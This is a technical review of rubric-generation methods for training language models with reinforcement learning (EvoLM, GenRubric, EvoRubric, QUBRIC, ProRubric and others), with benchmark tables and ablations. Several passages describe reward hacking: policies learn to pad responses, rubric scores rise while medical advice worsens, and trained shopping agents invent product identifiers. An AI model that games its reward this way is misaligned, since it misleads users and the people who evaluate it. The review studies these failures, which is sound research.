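Next, the researchers fine-tune Qwen3-8B to write the same rubrics from the prompts alone. The fine-tuned model has to predict the important difference between the two responses, which the original model could find by comparing them. For example, if rubrics for similar requests often mention access times, the fine-tuned model may learn to include them in the rubric for the email to the landlord.

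The researchers also fine-tune a judge. On average across their preference tests, the trained generator and judge chose the better response 70.1% of the time, compared with 57.7% when untrained Qwen3-8B filled both roles. This doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better criteria, because both the generator and the judge changed.

### EvoLM: a reward for separating two responses

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, train a generator without preference labels. A single model, Qwen3-8B, acts as both generator and policy, with different instructions for each role. The judge is Qwen3-1.7B, and its weights stay fixed. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps:

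- In the policy phase, the generator writes one rubric for each prompt, and the policy writes eight responses. The judge scores each response against the rubric, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards.
- In the generator phase, the researchers take two responses to a prompt, one of which they presume is better. The generator writes several rubrics without seeing either response. The judge scores both responses with each rubric, and GRPO reinforces rubrics that favour the presumed better one.

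Li and colleagues derive the generator's reward by treating the rubric as a hidden explanation for a preference. If J⁺ is the judge's score for the presumed better response and J⁻ is its score for the other, the probability of the preference is σ(J⁺ − J⁻), where σ is the logistic function. The generator should maximize the average log of this probability, minus a KL penalty for moving away from its starting version.

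In practice, the researchers use simpler rewards. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, gives the generator 1 if the judge ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The main run in the later version uses

R = 0.7(J⁺ − J⁻) + 0.3F

where F is 1 if the rubric follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the later of two emails to the landlord gives access times and the earlier one doesn't. The table shows what the generator might earn for four rubrics, all in the right format.

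| What the rubric emphasises | Later email | Earlier email | 0/1 reward | Margin reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Being practical | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Giving times for access | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Being as short as possible | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |

The 0/1 reward gives the same score to the vague criterion about being practical and the specific one about access. The margin reward scores the specific one higher because that criterion separates the emails more clearly.

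These rubrics allow partial credit. The generator is told to describe which responses should score 1, which should score 0 and, where useful, which should score in between. Only the generator's reward in the earlier version is binary.

### Deciding which response is better without labels

Li and colleagues construct the pairs from the policy's own responses in three ways:

- Temporal contrast pairs the policy's current response with one it wrote 20 to 100 training steps earlier, and treats the current one as better.
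- With an inferred question, the policy reads a response and guesses the prompt. It then answers the guessed prompt, and the method treats this new answer as worse. If the guess leaves out the 100-word limit, for example, the new email may be too long.
- With rubric conditioning, the policy writes one response with a rubric in view and another without it. The method treats the one written with the rubric as better.

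The paper's description of the method has all three active by default, but the ablation tables list temporal contrast alone as the main configuration.

Nobody compares the two responses, so all three methods rely on an assumption about which is better. Temporal contrast assumes that training has improved the policy. If the policy has learned to pad its emails, the later email will be longer, and the generator will earn rewards for criteria that favour padding. Those criteria will then train the policy to pad even more.

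Rubric conditioning can create a similar loop. If a rubric includes a remark about the weather as a criterion, the email written with the rubric will contain one and the other email probably won't. A criterion about the weather will then distinguish the two emails and earn a reward, even though the remark doesn't help the landlord. Detecting this drift requires a test from outside the loop.

### How a small judge can apply the rubric

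One of Li and colleagues' prompts asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Untrained Qwen3-8B wrote five criteria of equal weight. One was that the response correctly calculates the maximum area, which the judge can't check without knowing the area. The trained generator gave 80% of the weight to a criterion that the answer is 144. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters can look for that number even if it can't solve the problem.

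The same thing happens when the prompt asks for a summary that uses "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph and avoids "obsolete" and "manual". The untrained model wrote labels such as "Keyword Frequency", which don't specify which word to count. The trained generator included the words and the required number of uses in its criteria.

Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria that were only short labels fell from 21.9% with untrained Qwen3-8B to 0.3% after training. The share that included a specific value, such as a number or formula, rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. The average rubric shrank from five criteria to three, but the average criterion grew from 57 to 112 characters.

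This style comes only partly from training. The generator's instructions specify a "dealbreaker" criterion that contains the answer whenever a question has a short, checkable one, with a suggested weight of 0.8. An untrained baseline also put 68% of the weight on its largest criterion, but its criteria were much vaguer, and 65% of them were only labels. The instructions may therefore explain the concentrated weight, while training made the wording more precise.

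As with the Specify method, a wrong answer in the rubric rewards responses that repeat it. The risk is greater here because the generator and the policy are the same model and are likely to make the same mistakes. Some trained criteria also combine several requirements, such as the one about "innovation" and the forbidden words, although the instructions call for atomic criteria.

### A better generator, but is the policy better?

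Training improved how well the rubrics separate existing responses. With the 1.7B judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 26.2% to 46.0%, compared with 36.6% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. Most items in this benchmark require picking the best of four responses, so guessing would score about 25%. With Qwen3-8B, a judge the generator never trained with, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 62.4%. The gains were smaller or absent with judges from other model families.

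Li and colleagues also compared the generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics on pairs of responses to HealthBench prompts. The trained generator's rubrics ranked the responses the same way as the physicians' in 58.4% of cases, compared with 53.0% for rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B and 52.5% for those from GPT-4.1. The 1.7B judge applied all the generated rubrics, so GPT-4.1's might have done better with a more capable judge.

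The benefit to the policy is less certain. The table gives results after 500 policy updates. Its last two columns split the twelve-benchmark average into two coding tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and the other ten benchmarks. In sequential training, the researchers finish training the generator before starting on the policy.

| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | All twelve | Two coding tests | Other ten |
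|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 86.4 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1 rubrics | 36.6 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.7 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics | 26.2 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Best sequential training | 46.0 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 67.2 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 | 77.4 | 67.7 |

EvoLM's whole lead over the two untrained generators comes from coding. Across the other ten benchmarks, the three are level. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended requests, EvoLM scored 42.2, below GPT-4.1's rubrics (45.5) and untrained Qwen3-8B's (45.9). Developers also have less need of a rubric for coding, because they can run tests.

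The comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B before policy training, so it can't show how much any of these rewards helped. The Skywork reward model was by far the best at ranking existing responses but produced by far the worst policy, repeating a pattern from RLCF.

### What the ablations show

In the ablations, Li and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives some of the results, with the main configuration first.

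| Change | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| 0/1 reward, no reward for format | 37.9 | 69.5 |
| Margin reward, no reward for format | 37.2 | 66.9 |
| Pairs from inferred questions | 48.1 | 68.6 |
| Pairs from rubric conditioning | 48.4 | 68.6 |
| All three kinds of pair | 49.3 | 67.8 |
| 0.6B judge | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| 4B judge | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| 14B judge | 67.6 | 69.0 |

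The simple 0/1 reward trained a policy as good as the main one, even though only 23% of its rubrics still followed the required format by the end. Changing the instructions mattered more. With the same 0/1 reward, asking for 5 to 10 criteria without a dealbreaker lowered the policy's average from 69.5 to 67.6, a drop about as large as EvoLM's lead over untrained rubrics.

The judge's size had no consistent effect on the policy. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger judge handles vague criteria better, which puts less pressure on the generator to write precise ones. That could explain the 4B result, but not why the 14B judge did almost as well as the 1.7B one.

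The two versions of the paper also report different averages with the smallest judge, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The average is 67.9 in the later version and 70.0 in the earlier one, which is higher than any result in the later version. The later figure is still above the 66.7 for GPT-4.1's rubrics, although this judge ranked responses on RewardBench 2 no better than chance.

A judge that fails on RewardBench 2 may still give useful scores to the policy's own responses, or the policy's average may depend only weakly on how informative the reward is. A run with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations. The results have no error estimates, and HumanEval+ alone varied from 72 to 89 across the ablations, so differences of a point or two in the average may be due to chance.

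The approach also produced modest gains with other models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46.9 when trained with the finished generator's rubrics and 45.7 when trained with GPT-4.1's. When OLMo-3-7B was used in both roles from the start, it scored 64.0, compared with 63.9 when its generator was left untrained.

### GenRubric and EvoRubric: agreement among rubrics

Other methods use agreement among rubrics as evidence. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) both compare several rubrics for the same prompt. The table shows how these systems differ from OpenRubrics and EvoLM.

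| System | Who writes the rubrics | What the writer sees in use | What trains the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | The prompt | Rubrics that a model wrote from labelled pairs |
| EvoLM | Qwen3-8B, also the policy | The prompt | Pairs of the policy's own responses, one presumed better |
| GenRubric | Trained Qwen3 models, 4B to 14B | The prompt | An existing set of rubrics, then agreement among its own |
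| EvoRubric | Qwen3-8B or 14B, also the policy | The prompt, the policy's current responses and earlier criteria | A validity check, differences between responses, and agreement among rubrics |

Chen and colleagues first fine-tune their generator on 180,000 examples from *RubricHub* (2026), a large set of automatically generated rubrics, and 27,000 more that they synthesise themselves. The generator then learns from prompts without labels. For each prompt, it writes eight rubrics. A fixed model writes one response to satisfy each rubric, and then applies every rubric to every response. The main reward for rubric i is

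rᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Pⱼ

where m is the number of valid rubrics, sᵢⱼ is the score that the response written for rubric i receives under rubric j, and Pⱼ is the highest score possible under rubric j. A narrow rubric should lead to a response that does badly under the other seven, while a comprehensive one should lead to a response that does well under all of them.

Suppose only one of eight rubrics for the landlord's email has a criterion for access times. That rubric's email includes them, but the other seven rubrics give no credit for this, so the main reward doesn't rise much. GenRubric also gives a bonus of 0.1 times the standard deviation of the verdicts for criteria on which the eight responses differ. If only one email includes access times, the bonus is about 0.03. A criterion for a remark about the weather would earn the same bonus if only its own email included one. Agreement among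 rubrics therefore doesn't distinguish a requirement the other rubrics missed from one the generator made up.

Chen and colleagues tested the generators on 700 prompts in health, finance, law and research that had expert rubrics. They ranked responses from eight models with each generated rubric and with the expert one. Rubrics from the 8B version of GenRubric ordered 60.9% of response pairs the same way as the expert rubrics. The figure was 58.0% for GPT-5.2, 40.0% for ordinary Qwen3-8B, and 35.3% for the generator from *OpenRubrics*.

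Length probably explains part of this, since longer rubrics produce fewer ties. GenRubric's rubrics average 1,253 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 647 for GPT-5.2's and 188 for those from *OpenRubrics*. The comparison with Qwen3-8B also combines the effect of learning from agreement with that of fine-tuning on more than 200,000 rubrics.

Besides the prompt, EvoRubric's generator takes eight of the policy's current responses, a fixed set of base criteria and up to ten criteria it discovered earlier, then writes four sets of new criteria. This is candidate-based generation with responses that are updated as the policy changes, so a criterion can drop out once every response meets it.

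Three signals make up most of the generator's reward. First, a frozen copy of the initial policy checks whether each criterion is factually sound, justified by the request and not redundant. Second, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, scores the current responses on the criteria that pass, and the reward is higher when the criteria distinguish between those responses. Third, the reward is higher when the scores from one set of criteria correlate with the average scores from the other sets.

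Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts in several ways and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the results against HealthBench's criteria. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 34.2 |
| Fixed, written by a model | 38.9 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 41.8 |
| Updated by a frozen Qwen3-8B | 39.5 |
| Updated by GPT-4.1 | 42.3 |
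| EvoRubric, starting from expert criteria | 44.6 |
| EvoRubric, starting from model-written criteria | 45.1 |

With fixed rubrics, training on the experts' criteria produced a policy 2.9 points better than training on the model's criteria. That advantage disappeared with EvoRubric, which suggests that adding criteria during training can make up for a weaker starting rubric. However, only the starting rubric could have been written from the prompt alone.

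EvoRubric's advantage was smaller in human evaluation than on the benchmark. In a blind comparison on 50 medical prompts, people preferred EvoRubric's response in 24 cases and that of the policy trained with GPT-4.1's criteria in 19. EvoRubric's responses were more concise and relevant, but people more often judged the other policy's responses complete.

Agreement worked well only when combined with the validity check. Without the check, the HealthBench score fell by 2 points, and the score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, fell to 47.8, below the untrained policy's 49.3. Annotators found that 39.1% of the criteria kept without the check were invalid, compared with 5.1% of those kept with it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between rubrics doesn't mean they are correct.

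### Following criteria the model didn't think to follow

A copy of the model that first wrote those invalid criteria removed most of them. This raises the question of how a model can learn from criteria written by a model no stronger than itself. If it already knows that an email should give access times, it could include them without being trained to.

However, a model may not use everything it knows when it writes a response. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) measured how much better a model does when it can read the rubric before answering. The rubrics came from RubricHub, so neither the model nor the researchers wrote them.

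| Model | Medical, prompt only | Medical, with rubric | Science, prompt only | Science, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 83.6 |

Qwen-2.5-7B's medical score rose by 45 points, without any training, when the model had the list of criteria. It could therefore write responses that met most of them, but usually didn't without the list.

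The same rubric served as both the instructions and the test, so the 45-point increase doesn't show that the model's medical advice improved by that much. If a criterion names the right scan for a ureteric stone, the model can copy the name without knowing why it is right. Following a wrong or trivial criterion also raises the score. The increase reflects both knowledge the model already had and information the rubric supplied. Independent criteria, such as physicians' rubrics that the model hasn't read, would help separate the two.

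Rezaei and colleagues used this difference to train the model without a judge. The student gets only the prompt and writes a response. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also gets the rubric. At every token of the student's response, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

For example, the student may be about to end its email to the landlord with "Kind regards". The teacher's input includes a criterion about access times, so the teacher gives more probability to a sentence that begins "I am at home". Training makes the student slightly more likely to write such a sentence, even without the criterion in its input. GRPO would give the whole email one reward, whereas this method teaches the student at which word to write something different.

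Models keep only part of the benefit when they can no longer read the rubric. In the training experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 25.1 to 37.0 on RubricHub's medical prompts, about a quarter of the 45-point increase it got from reading the rubric. On HealthBench, it rose from 23.5 to 30.1. That 6.6-point gain is better evidence of improvement, because neither the student nor the teacher had the physicians' criteria. However, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained 7.5 points on RubricHub and nothing on HealthBench.

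The researchers also trained the same models with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Qwen-2.5-7B then scored 35.5 on RubricHub and 32.9 on HealthBench. Across four models, self-distillation raised scores on the medical tests by an average of 6.1 points and GRPO by 5.9, so neither was clearly better. Self-distillation did not need the judge, which GRPO called about a million times for the medical prompts.

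### The gap between producing and checking

A model may also be able to recognise a better response than it usually writes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a generation-verification gap. A model has this gap if, for some N, the response it picks from N of its own is better on average than a single response it writes.

In a test for the gap, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B wrote several stories for each prompt. Each model compared every pair of its own stories, which takes 28 comparisons for eight stories, and chose the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with ordinary ones. The chosen stories won more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. Their advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model.

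The gap explains how a policy can learn from a judge no more capable than itself. Some of the policy's responses are better than its average, and if the judge can identify them often enough, GRPO can make them more common. However, the test depends on GPT-5.2's preferences in fiction, and a preference the judge shares with GPT-5.2 would look like an ability to identify quality.

Rubric Curriculum RL uses the gap for training. Motwani and colleagues supply an ordered list of general criteria instead of having a model write new ones for each prompt. A frozen copy of the initial policy compares responses in pairs, one criterion at a time. A response's reward on a criterion is the share of the other responses it beats, so the responses can't all get the maximum reward.

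Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest has half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. At step 350, for example, the fourth criterion has half the weight and the other three have one sixth each. Changing the reward is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the weaknesses of any single criterion for too long.

On FictionBench, a story-writing benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons. A policy trained with a fixed rubric in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards* won 57.5%. In one run with a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum while the win rate did not consistently improve. Human readers also preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

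The method also beat prompt-specific rubrics on HealthBench. General criteria had done worse than specific ones in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but those criteria all applied from the start, and the judge scored each response separately. Together, the studies suggest that how a judge applies criteria can matter as much as how specific the criteria are.

A judge that looks at one criterion at a time doesn't make up for a missing criterion, even if it is better at checking than at producing. For example, a judge that only has to decide which of two emails is more polite has no reason to prefer the one that tells the landlord when to come, though it might if it compared the emails as a whole.

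## QUBRIC: when the prompt is too open to yield precise criteria

Most of the methods so far take the user's prompt as given and try to write better criteria for it. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the prompt itself limits how good the criteria can be, so its system rewrites the prompt before writing the rubric.

One of QUBRIC's examples is the prompt "explain machine learning". Good explanations could cover so many different things that no rubric could list them all. The generator can fall back on a criterion such as "gives an accurate explanation", but then the judge has to supply the facts, as it does with "gives the correct dose" for bicarbonate.

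Judges agree more often on criteria that contain the facts (average kappa 0.72) than on criteria that leave the facts to the judge (0.61). The lower figure comes from only 59 cases. Openness also makes grading less consistent, though the effect is small. The researchers sorted prompts into four groups by how much the policy's responses varied. Judges disagreed on 12.1% of verdicts in the least varied group and 17.6% in the most varied.

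The paper's own sample suggests that open prompts can also lead to criteria that are precise but arbitrary. Of 422 criteria written for original, unedited prompts, 67% checked for a specific fact or detail. One user asked for a form for editing a user profile, built with the web framework Angular. The rubric required particular fields, such as a date of birth, and a function called getErrorMessage(), none of which the user had requested. A different form that works equally well would lose points. The generator had compared two responses before writing the criteria, so it may have copied details from the better one. A generator that sees only the prompt might write vaguer criteria.

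### A narrower prompt that every response fails

An obvious remedy is to have a model rewrite the prompt to be more specific. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a user's question about safe testosterone levels in men. The table compares that rewrite with QUBRIC's, for which the model also received points that a good answer should contain. Testosterone levels are in nanograms per decilitre (ng/dL). The researchers checked each criterion on four responses from the policy.

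| | Simple narrowing | QUBRIC |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | What upper limit does the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline give for men aged 20 to 50? | A sports-medicine consultant finds a level of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter's annual health check |
| One criterion | States that the guideline gives 916 ng/dL (none of the four pass) | Includes ruling out natural causes (responses 1 and 3 pass) |
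| Another criterion | Attributes the figure to the guideline (none pass) | Includes checking for outside sources of testosterone (responses 2, 3 and 4 pass) |
| Criteria that some responses meet and others fail | 0 of 6 | 10 of 13 |

If the two criteria shown made up each rubric, with equal weights, GRPO would calculate these advantages:

| Response | Reward, simple narrowing | Advantage | Reward, QUBRIC | Advantage |
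|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

With four equal rewards, every advantage is zero, so the simply narrowed prompt teaches the policy nothing.

In QUBRIC's full reward, the rubric has a weight of 0.7, and a fixed set of general criteria, such as safety and formatting, has a weight of 0.3. Suppose all four responses to a prompt about hormones fail the whole rubric, and one also fails half of the general criteria. That response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, so the policy might learn only about formatting from that prompt.

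These failures happened because the policy had no access to the documents it was asked about. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to fabricated references to documents that don't exist, but this is true of only one of their three examples, which asks about a customer's complaint email that the user never supplied. The other two ask about real documents. One is a 2018 Endocrine Society guideline, listed in *Evolution of Guidelines for Testosterone Replacement Therapy*, and the other is a glossary published by ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers. A policy with web search might be able to look up the answers to those two.

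Some of the criteria that every response failed are also reasonable. For the glossary prompt, one criterion required the response to say that it couldn't access the document, but all four responses answered anyway. A policy should learn to admit this kind of limitation, but GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in at least one response.

### Rewriting the prompt and its criteria

QUBRIC first collects answers from four stronger models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model breaks these answers into key points, each a single piece of knowledge that a full answer should contain. QUBRIC prioritizes rewriting the prompts on which the four models disagree.

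For a user who asked how to do "machine learning trading", the key points included transaction costs, overfitting and look-ahead bias, in which a trading model is tested on data it couldn't have had at the time. The system chooses at most two key points and writes a scenario to which they are the only valid core answer. Here it chose look-ahead bias and wrote a prompt in which a trader's model is 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading, and its software processes all the data before separating the training set from the test set. The user has to find and fix the flaw.

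The scenario often sets a limit of two or three sentences, so the policy can't earn points by mentioning everything. Another check discards prompts that give away the answer, contradict themselves, have the wrong difficulty, or no longer match their key points.

The generator then writes criteria by comparing a stronger model's response with the policy's, a method called contrastive generation. It draws criteria from content that only the better response has, from explicit constraints, and from content common to both responses. The last two sources can produce criteria that the policy already meets. In a sample of rewritten prompts, 13.5% of criteria concerned the response's structure, and the initial policy met all of them.

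A criterion that separates responses can still be arbitrary. QUBRIC turned the request for a profile form into a scenario about a healthcare application. One of the new criteria requires signals, an Angular feature that one of four responses used. GRPO can use this criterion for training because the responses differ on it, but other features might work equally well. The trials in *Rubrics on Trial* would be one way to test whether they do.

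### Keeping prompts the policy sometimes passes

In the last step before training, QUBRIC filters the prompts, keeping one only if the initial policy's pass rate on its rubric is between 20% and 50%. Filtering by pass rate predates rubrics. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied it to math problems and repeated the check during training, whereas QUBRIC filters once.

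For a single pass/fail reward, the probability that N responses include both a pass and a fail is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the pass rate. With eight responses, the number QUBRIC samples, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives a probability of 99% at a pass rate of 50% and 66% at 12.5%. At 20%, the bottom of QUBRIC's range, the formula gives 83%. At 5%, it falls to 34%, according to *ThinkPrior* (2026).

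A rubric has several criteria, so its average pass rate can be misleading. Suppose every email to the landlord asks for the repair and mentions Monday, but exceeds 100 words and omits access times. If the four criteria have equal weight, every email scores 50%. A filter based on the average score would keep the prompt, but every email would have an advantage of zero because the scores are identical.

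This extreme case may be rare, but mixtures of this kind are common. *RuACT* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*. For 75% of groups, the rubric had at least one criterion that every response failed and at least one that every response met. Of the criteria checked in training, 25% were failed by every response in the group and 36% were met by every response, so 61% had no effect on the advantages.

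*RuACT* tries to recover these criteria instead of filtering them out. In a test of 100 criteria that no response had met, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of responses meeting it from 1.1% to 91.3%. Rezaei and colleagues found a similar increase when they gave models the whole rubric, and *RuACT* uses similar self-distillation to teach the failed criteria. It also splits criteria that all responses meet, much as RRD splits those that too many meet. After this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.1 on four medical and science benchmarks, compared with 56.5 after ordinary GRPO. The same approach might teach a policy to admit that it can't access a glossary, whereas QUBRIC's filter would tend to discard that criterion.

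A filter based on the initial policy can also go out of date. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with EvoLM's alternating phases and tested it on 100 fixed prompts. The share of prompts with equal rewards rose from 29% at step 800 to 44% at step 1,000, even though the generator was also learning. QUBRIC is less exposed because its main run lasts 60 steps, or about one pass through its 8,000 prompts.

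Pass rates also don't show how much a policy will learn from a prompt. *Where Groups Split* (2026) split the math problems with the lowest pass rates into two halves with the same average pass rate, using a score meant to predict which problems would be useful. Qwen3-1.7B reached 40.1% accuracy after training on the more promising half and 32.8% after training on the other. Filtering also seems to help most when the available prompts are hard. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), choosing prompts by predicted success gave a significant gain in four of the five settings where average predicted success was below 50%, and in none of the seven where it was above.

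### How much each part contributed

Zhang and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5-32B that had undergone supervised fine-tuning and trained it on rewritten prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the rubrics and judged the responses. The table gives Arena-Hard scores for the full method and for versions with one part changed.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
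|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy) | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| QUBRIC | 76.5 | 58.9 |
| Original prompts with rubrics | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Prompts reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| Criteria from the stronger response alone | 71.1 | 53.9 |
| No filter | 69.7 | 56.1 |

Training with QUBRIC raised the score on hard prompts by 5.5 points, while training on the original prompts lowered it by 2.4. The size of the gain depends on the grader, and it was 2.6 points when the researchers rescored the models with Claude Sonnet 4.6. QUBRIC also lowered the IFEval score from 84.0 to 82.3, so the policy became slightly worse at following exact constraints.

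Removing the filter lowered performance on hard prompts by 6.8 points, and removing the comparison with the policy's response lowered it by 5.4. Either change eliminated the gain over the fine-tuned policy. Removing the key points lowered performance by only 2.9 points, which is surprising given the paper's emphasis on prompts that every response fails. The filter may explain this, because a prompt on which the policy fails every criterion has a pass rate of zero and shouldn't reach training.

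The paper doesn't make clear whether the run on the original prompts used the filter. If it didn't, some of QUBRIC's 7.9-point lead over that run could come from discarding unhelpful prompts rather than from rewriting. The filter's exact limits seem to matter less. Under the newer judge, ranges of 10–30% and 40–60% gave scores of 69.9 and 70.3, compared with 71.2 for the usual range.

None of these versions uses direct generation. Even the one without the comparison gives the generator a stronger model's response, which makes it closer to reference-guided generation. The experiments support the claim that the prompt limits the rubric, but they don't show whether a generator could write good criteria from a rewritten prompt alone. This is worth testing because a scenario contains much of the information an open prompt lacks. QUBRIC currently needs answers from four stronger models and a response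 from the policy to produce a usable rubric.

QUBRIC also needs the general criteria. In a separate experiment with a shopping assistant, training on prompt-specific criteria alone gave an average helpfulness of 69.7, up from 54.8 with automatically checkable rewards. But duplicate recommendations rose from 2.8% to 13.2%, and invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Adding five general criteria aimed at these faults reduced the rates to 1.6% and 7.7%, while helpfulness fell only slightly, to 68.8. As with RLCF's universal requirement, people had to add these criteria because the individual prompts didn't supply them.

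### From scenarios back to open prompts

Users will keep sending open prompts after training. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test models. It labelled 76% open-ended and 18% incomplete, meaning they lacked essential information.

There is some evidence that training on scenarios helps with such prompts. QUBRIC's creative-writing score rose by 7.3 points, although its training prompts were reasoning problems with a definite core answer. It also gained an average of 6.3 points on three benchmarks outside its training data: MoReBench (moral reasoning), PLawBench (Chinese law) and MuSR (reasoning about stories). The 4.3-point gain on MuSR doesn't depend on a model judge. Each result comes from a single run.

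The most relevant results are from PLawBench, where the score rose by 12.6 points for drafting legal documents and by 10.7 for consultations, in which the model has to identify the facts missing from a client's ambiguous account. It rose by only 3.2 for analysing cases, which depends more on knowing the law. The policy therefore seems to have learned something about reasoning that carries over to less well-defined tasks. But the overall PLawBench gain was 8.9 points with the original judge and 4.2 with the newer one, so the gains on individual tasks may be too high.

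Scenarios give the policy little practice in deciding what an open prompt calls for. QUBRIC might rewrite the request for an email to the landlord so that the tenant works nights and the repairer visits only on weekday mornings. The generator could then write a precise criterion that the email offer a weekday morning, and the policy would learn to use a schedule when it has one. But the real tenant gave no schedule, so a good response would leave a blank or ask. Similarly, a good response to the person who wanted to know about safe testosterone levels may need to ask about their age or health, but the policy has no reason to ask when the scenario supplies all the facts. RubricBench's generated rubrics had the same weakness when they rewarded calculations that used an invented interest rate.

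Another option is to keep the open prompt and give the judge more context. Malaviya and colleagues attached follow-up questions and answers to prompts, such as whether someone asking about coffee has high blood pressure. This raised agreement between model judges by roughly 3 to 10 points. In one version, only the judges saw the context. They used the method only for evaluation. As a training reward, scoring each email against several tenants' schedules could favour an email that leaves the day blank over one that makes up Thursday, because the blank would suit every tenant.

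## ProRubric: rising rubric scores and worsening answers

The methods so far try to improve the criteria, the prompts or the model that writes the criteria, and most of them then add up the judge's verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a paper from September 2026, argues that adding up the verdicts is itself harmful. In its medical experiments, policies trained on a weighted sum met more criteria than before but gave worse advice. The paper's remedy, ProRubric (protocol-level rubrics), groups a long list of criteria into a few broad ones.

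### Judging the answers by other criteria

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, which have about 30 criteria each. Doubao-mini judged which criteria each response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

They then tested the policies on HealthBench with two sets of physicians' criteria. The first set is specific to each conversation, and most papers report the score on this set. The researchers call it "rubric coverage", but "rubric score" is clearer because the score measures responses rather than the rubric's completeness. The second set has 34 consensus criteria about whether the response makes the right decision for the user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers call the score on this set "appropriateness".

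Neither set appeared in training, so the rubric score differs from the training reward, though both reward a long list of specific points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets. Its verdicts on the consensus criteria agreed with physicians' almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (a balanced F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65). It did worst on criteria for complex responses, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.57 for physicians.

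| Policy | 4B, rubric score | 4B, appropriateness | 8B, rubric score | 8B, appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 31.4 | 62.5 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 45.8 |

At both model sizes, training on the weighted sum raised the rubric score by about 5 points and reduced appropriateness by more than half. Much of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the 4B runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. The size of the drop depends on the judge. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, it was only 8 points.

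The researchers also trained a 4B policy in each of three other domains. To compare domains, they scored responses on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful or repeated material. Two judges, who saw no rubric, also compared the untrained model's responses with those of the policy trained on the weighted sum. The percentages exclude ties and inconsistent verdicts.

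| Domain | Change in general score, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

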